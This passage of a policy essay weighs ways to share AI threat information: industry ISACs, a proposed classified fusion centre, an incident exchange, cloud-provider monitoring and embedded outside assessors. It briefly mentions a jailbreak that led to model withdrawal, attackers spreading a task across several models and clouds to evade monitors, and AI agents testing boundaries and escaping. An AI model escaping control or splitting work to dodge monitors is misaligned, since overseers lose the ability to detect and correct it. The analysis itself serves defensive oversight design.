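The information technology industry already has a centre, the IT-ISAC, which opposes creating another. Its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has set up separate ISACs for phishing or custom malware. The IT-ISAC already has forums for AI threats, exchanges information with other industries' centres, and has trusted ways to receive sensitive information from the government. It argues that nothing now prevents officials from sharing the AI threats they know about. CISA had published a voluntary process for sharing information about AI security in January 2025, six months before the Action Plan (CISA, 2025).

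The IT-ISAC clearly stands to gain from this argument, but it is a good one for attacks on ordinary companies, because a bank needs to block a phishing page whether a person or an AI model wrote it. The argument is weaker for evidence that AI developers hold, such as an attacker's conversations with a model. These can reveal a plan before any victim exists, and centres that mainly exchange details of attacks on their members have little experience with them. The developers could form a special group inside the IT-ISAC, which would be cheaper than a new centre. Neither arrangement would find an attack whose parts all looked harmless unless the members agreed to share information about more than known threats.

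### A centre for secret intelligence

Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, made her proposal after a dispute over two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which the government forced the company to withdraw on 12 June 2026. Anthropic disputed the decision, saying a narrow jailbreak had triggered it, and restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government. Hersman argues that both sides had to improvise because they had no regular way to share facts. She expects the next such crisis to involve biological weapons, for which the government and AI companies lack the kind of established channels that exist for cyber threats.

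Under her plan, AI companies would report suspicious behaviour, high-risk prompts and outputs, and signs that foreign governments were targeting or misusing their models. Intelligence agencies would add what they knew about people trying to obtain weapons. Staff with security clearance would analyse both together, then write less secret versions for company employees without clearance. AI companies employ many foreign citizens, who could not get clearance, so only a small group at each company would see the full intelligence.

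Combining AI companies' data with government intelligence could reveal patterns that the companies could not find by sharing data only with one another. For example, an agency might know that a small trading firm is a front for a weapons programme, while an AI company has a customer at that firm who asks unusually detailed questions about growing bacteria. To the company, the questions might look like a student's, and the agency might not know that the firm is working on biology. Together, the two pieces of evidence would justify an investigation.

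However, Hersman would keep identifiable user logs out of the centre, which would protect customers but make it harder to match the trading firm to its account. The companies could replace names with codes, as the Dutch banks did, and let the centre look for a code that matched a name on the agencies' list. The centre would still miss an attack made up of harmless-looking requests, because companies would send only prompts they already considered risky.

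The centre would also need stronger legal protection than an exchange between companies would, because the Stored Communications Act limits what messaging and storage companies may tell the government about their customers. Hersman wants a safe harbour for companies that act in good faith, and rules that stop the government from using the information they share for regulation or law enforcement. She also notes that sending weapons-related findings to the wrong person can break export control law, so lawyers may think it safer not to share them. To reduce antitrust risk, companies would send anonymised data to the centre instead of to one another.

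Her barrier against law enforcement would be hard to maintain in the most serious cases. If the centre found someone building a weapon, it would have to tell people with the power to intervene. A company deciding what to report would therefore have reason to think its information might reach the police.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, prefers using an existing office to creating a joint body. Its *After Mythos* proposes that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, should combine information about AI risks from across the government. This would be quicker to set up, but companies would have less say in how the government used their information.

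### The Senate investigation of 2012

The United States already has many fusion centres. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, states and cities set them up so that local police and federal officials could combine information about terrorism and other threats. In October 2012 a US Senate subcommittee published a report highly critical of them, *Federal Support for and Involvement in State and Local Fusion Centers*.

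The investigators reviewed 610 reports that DHS staff at the centres drafted over 13 months in 2009 and 2010. DHS cancelled 188 of them. Of the 386 unclassified reports it published, only 94 had any connection to terrorism. Many of those appeared months late, and more than a quarter duplicated information that the FBI had shared faster. The investigators found no report that uncovered a terrorist threat or helped stop an active plot.

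DHS could not say exactly how much it had spent on the centres since 2003, and its estimates ranged from $289 million to $1.4 billion. The investigators also found drafts about lawful activity, including one about a Muslim community group's list of recommended books. DHS reviewers had stopped many such drafts, but the department kept copies of cancelled drafts for a year or more.

Analysts can easily link unrelated records by mistake, even when each record is accurate. In November 2011 the Illinois fusion centre wrongly reported that a hacker in Russia had broken a water utility's pump. The centre had connected the pump's failure to a login from Russia in the utility's records, dated five months earlier. The login belonged to a contractor who was travelling there with his family, and federal investigators found no sign of an attack.

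DHS called the Senate report "out of date, inaccurate and misleading" and argued that the investigators had overlooked the centres' value to local police and the federal government. Joe Lieberman, who chaired the subcommittee's parent committee, also disagreed with the report and cited terrorism cases in which he said the centres had helped. The defenders had a point, because the investigators mainly counted written reports sent to Washington, and a centre can help a local detective without writing one. But a few successful cases do not show that the centres were worth their cost, and the reply did little to answer the complaints about lawful activity.

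Unlike these, Hersman's centre would be a single body with a narrow subject. She models it on the National Counterterrorism Center, which combines intelligence from across the federal government. That centre has had failures. On 25 December 2009 a passenger tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit, although his father had warned a US embassy about him the month before. A White House review found that the government had enough information to uncover the plot, but that analysts had not put it together. A new AI centre could fail in the same way if nobody there had the time, or a particular reason, to compare two reports.

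### An exchange for incidents and near misses

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would focus on what goes wrong with AI systems. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of technology organisations led by the chip maker NVIDIA, announced the plan on 4 August 2026. Organisations would report incidents and near misses in confidence, participants would work out what had happened, and other affected organisations would receive a prompt warning. Muncaster reports that SAFE might then publish tests and detection rules for others to use. No single company could control its findings. The plan is still a draft, and the alliance has asked the public to help write the rules.

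SAFE could be good at finding behaviour too rare for one organisation to recognise. Suppose 20 organisations each see a certain kind of near miss about once a year, and people start to take it seriously after the third case. An organisation working alone would wait three years on average. If all 20 report to SAFE, the third report should arrive in about eight weeks. If only five do, it would take about seven months.

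Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, because an agent that tests a boundary and fails never makes the news. But organisations can only report near misses they recognise, and OpenAI's leaders did not recognise the importance of the agents' message board before the break-in at Hugging Face.

The draft respects existing legal and contractual duties but gives companies no new protection. Lawyers who already advise against disclosing near misses would have little reason to change their advice. Because SAFE collects descriptions of incidents rather than unflagged records, it could show that the same failure had occurred in 20 places but would probably not find a single attack spread across them.

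### Connecting use with harm

Stein and colleagues propose that governments connect three kinds of information. Model hosts, the companies that run models on their servers, can report how much each industry and region uses the models. Application developers know what people use a model for, such as screening job applications. Incident reports and surveys of the people affected show what happened as a result. For example, the language-learning company Duolingo has used OpenAI's GPT-4 in its app, so the two companies know different things about the same use.

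Connecting the three could reveal a distributed pattern that doesn't involve an attack. Suppose ten employers screen applicants with AI systems that each wrongly reject 5% of qualified people. If the systems make independent mistakes, almost no qualified applicant will be rejected by all ten. If all the employers use the same model and it makes the same mistakes each time, one qualified applicant in 20 will be rejected everywhere. Each employer sees a 5% error rate in both cases. A government that knew which model each employer used could tell these cases apart without reading any applications.

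The same data would be of little use against an attacker, whose few hundred requests would not be noticeable in a national total. Adding detail about individual users would make the data more useful against attackers, but also much more intrusive.

Stein and colleagues suggest that governments could begin with voluntary requests. Britain's statistics office already receives totals from payment companies this way. But the companies that cooperate may differ from those that refuse, so the results could be misleading. Governments could instead require reports, as Britain does with some business surveys. The EU's AI Act already requires companies to report serious incidents. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that data on AI use can reveal commercial opportunities to rivals. But promising companies complete confidentiality can set their commercial interests against public safety.

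### Monitoring by cloud companies

Cloud companies could look for patterns spread across several developers' models without waiting for a new body. Amazon's Bedrock service, for instance, offers models from Anthropic, Meta and Mistral through one customer account. If a customer divided a task among those models, Amazon could link the parts by account number, which the three developers could not do. It could use a monitor like the one Brown and colleagues built to examine requests to all the models together.

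A careful attacker could avoid this by using different clouds. Suppose an attacker needs two models, each available from its developer and from the same three clouds. If the attacker chose a source for each model at random, both would come from the same cloud only 3 times in 16. Attackers who prefer one account and one bill would be easier to catch. The attack on Mexican agencies suggests that some attackers make little effort to hide their use of several models.

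Cloud companies can also see some use of downloadable models, because many customers run them on rented servers. A company that runs the model itself receives the prompts, while one that only rents out the server normally sees how much computing power the customer uses. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, include control of cloud services among the ways to govern AI beyond testing each model before release. They argue that more of a system's ability now comes from what people add afterwards, such as extra computing power or software that coordinates several agents. A small model with more computing power can sometimes match a larger one, so unusually heavy computing use might be a useful warning sign, though it would also be common among honest customers with hard problems. Nine of the eleven people who wrote the paper work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company sells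 cloud services.

The main obstacle is the privacy that cloud companies have promised. Stein and colleagues note that users and application developers often expect privacy from the host, although a host may still process data anonymously for safety. Businesses that chose a cloud service because it kept their prompts from the model's developer would object if the cloud company began reading them. Cloud companies also compete with some of the developers whose models they host. Google, for example, sells both its own models and Anthropic's, so Anthropic would want firm limits on what Google could learn about Anthropic's customers.

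### Assessors inside the companies

Outside assessors have recently gained unusually broad access to AI companies' internal records. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced employee-like access for six people from METR. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR therefore works inside two leading competitors.

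The terms of METR's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic do not seem to make it a shared monitor. Each agreement is with one company. At OpenAI, assessors work within an agreed scope, and the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays before they publish. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. METR can compare what it publishes about the two companies, but it probably could not share one's confidential records with the other without permission from both.

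Redactions can remove much of the most useful evidence. In a November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster. Evidence of misbehaviour may be less valuable to a rival, but a detailed description of how an agent escaped could reveal a lot about how the company trains and tests its models.

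Anthropic likens its assessors to resident bank examiners. A bank examiner reports to a supervisor that oversees many banks and can compare them, but METR has no such authority. The assessors also mainly study the companies' models and safety practices, not their customers. Still, an assessor who has seen a strange behaviour at one company knows what to look for at another. The two companies could easily use this knowledge by letting METR ask both the same questions and tell each whether the other had seen the same behaviour.

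### The danger of one large store

A body that collected conversations from several AI companies would be a valuable target for hackers. Suppose ten companies each have a 2% chance a year of having all their records stolen. On average, hackers would take about 2% of the total each year, usually from one company at a time. If a central store held a copy of everything and was equally secure, the average would roughly double, and there would be a 2% chance each year of losing everything at once. Hackers can breach government stores too. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people.

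Collecting only the most dangerous conversations would expose far fewer people, but anyone who stole the data would get an already sorted collection of successful jailbreaks, detailed answers about weapons and evidence of which attacks had escaped detection. Stein and colleagues warn that information about misuse could help hostile groups to plan.

The people allowed to use the store may also find new purposes for it. In March 2012 the US attorney general approved rules that let the National Counterterrorism Center keep certain government data about Americans with no known link to terrorism for up to five years, instead of 180 days. The reason was understandable, since a harmless-looking record may become important later, but it would also apply to almost any AI conversation. People tell AI models about their health, beliefs and legal troubles, so a searchable store of these conversations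 would show the authorities more about people's private lives than payment records do.

Courts can also demand records for purposes unrelated to security. In 2025 a judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, and later to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. A shared monitoring body could receive similar orders covering every company's users.

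Short storage limits would reduce all of these risks, but they would also hide slow attacks. A monitor that kept records for 30 days would have deleted those from the beginning of the attack on Mexican agencies before the attack ended. Hersman's plan would instead limit what companies send, and the federation that Bollinger and colleagues propose would spread the work among several organisations.

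Another option is for the shared body to leave the records with the companies and send them questions. It might ask how many accounts had used a certain set of instructions, or whether a payment card appeared in a company's records, and receive only the answer. Hackers who broke into its systems would find questions and answers instead of conversations. Someone could still misuse the system by asking about journalists or political opponents, so each company would need the right to refuse a question, and an independent auditor would need a permanent record of every question.
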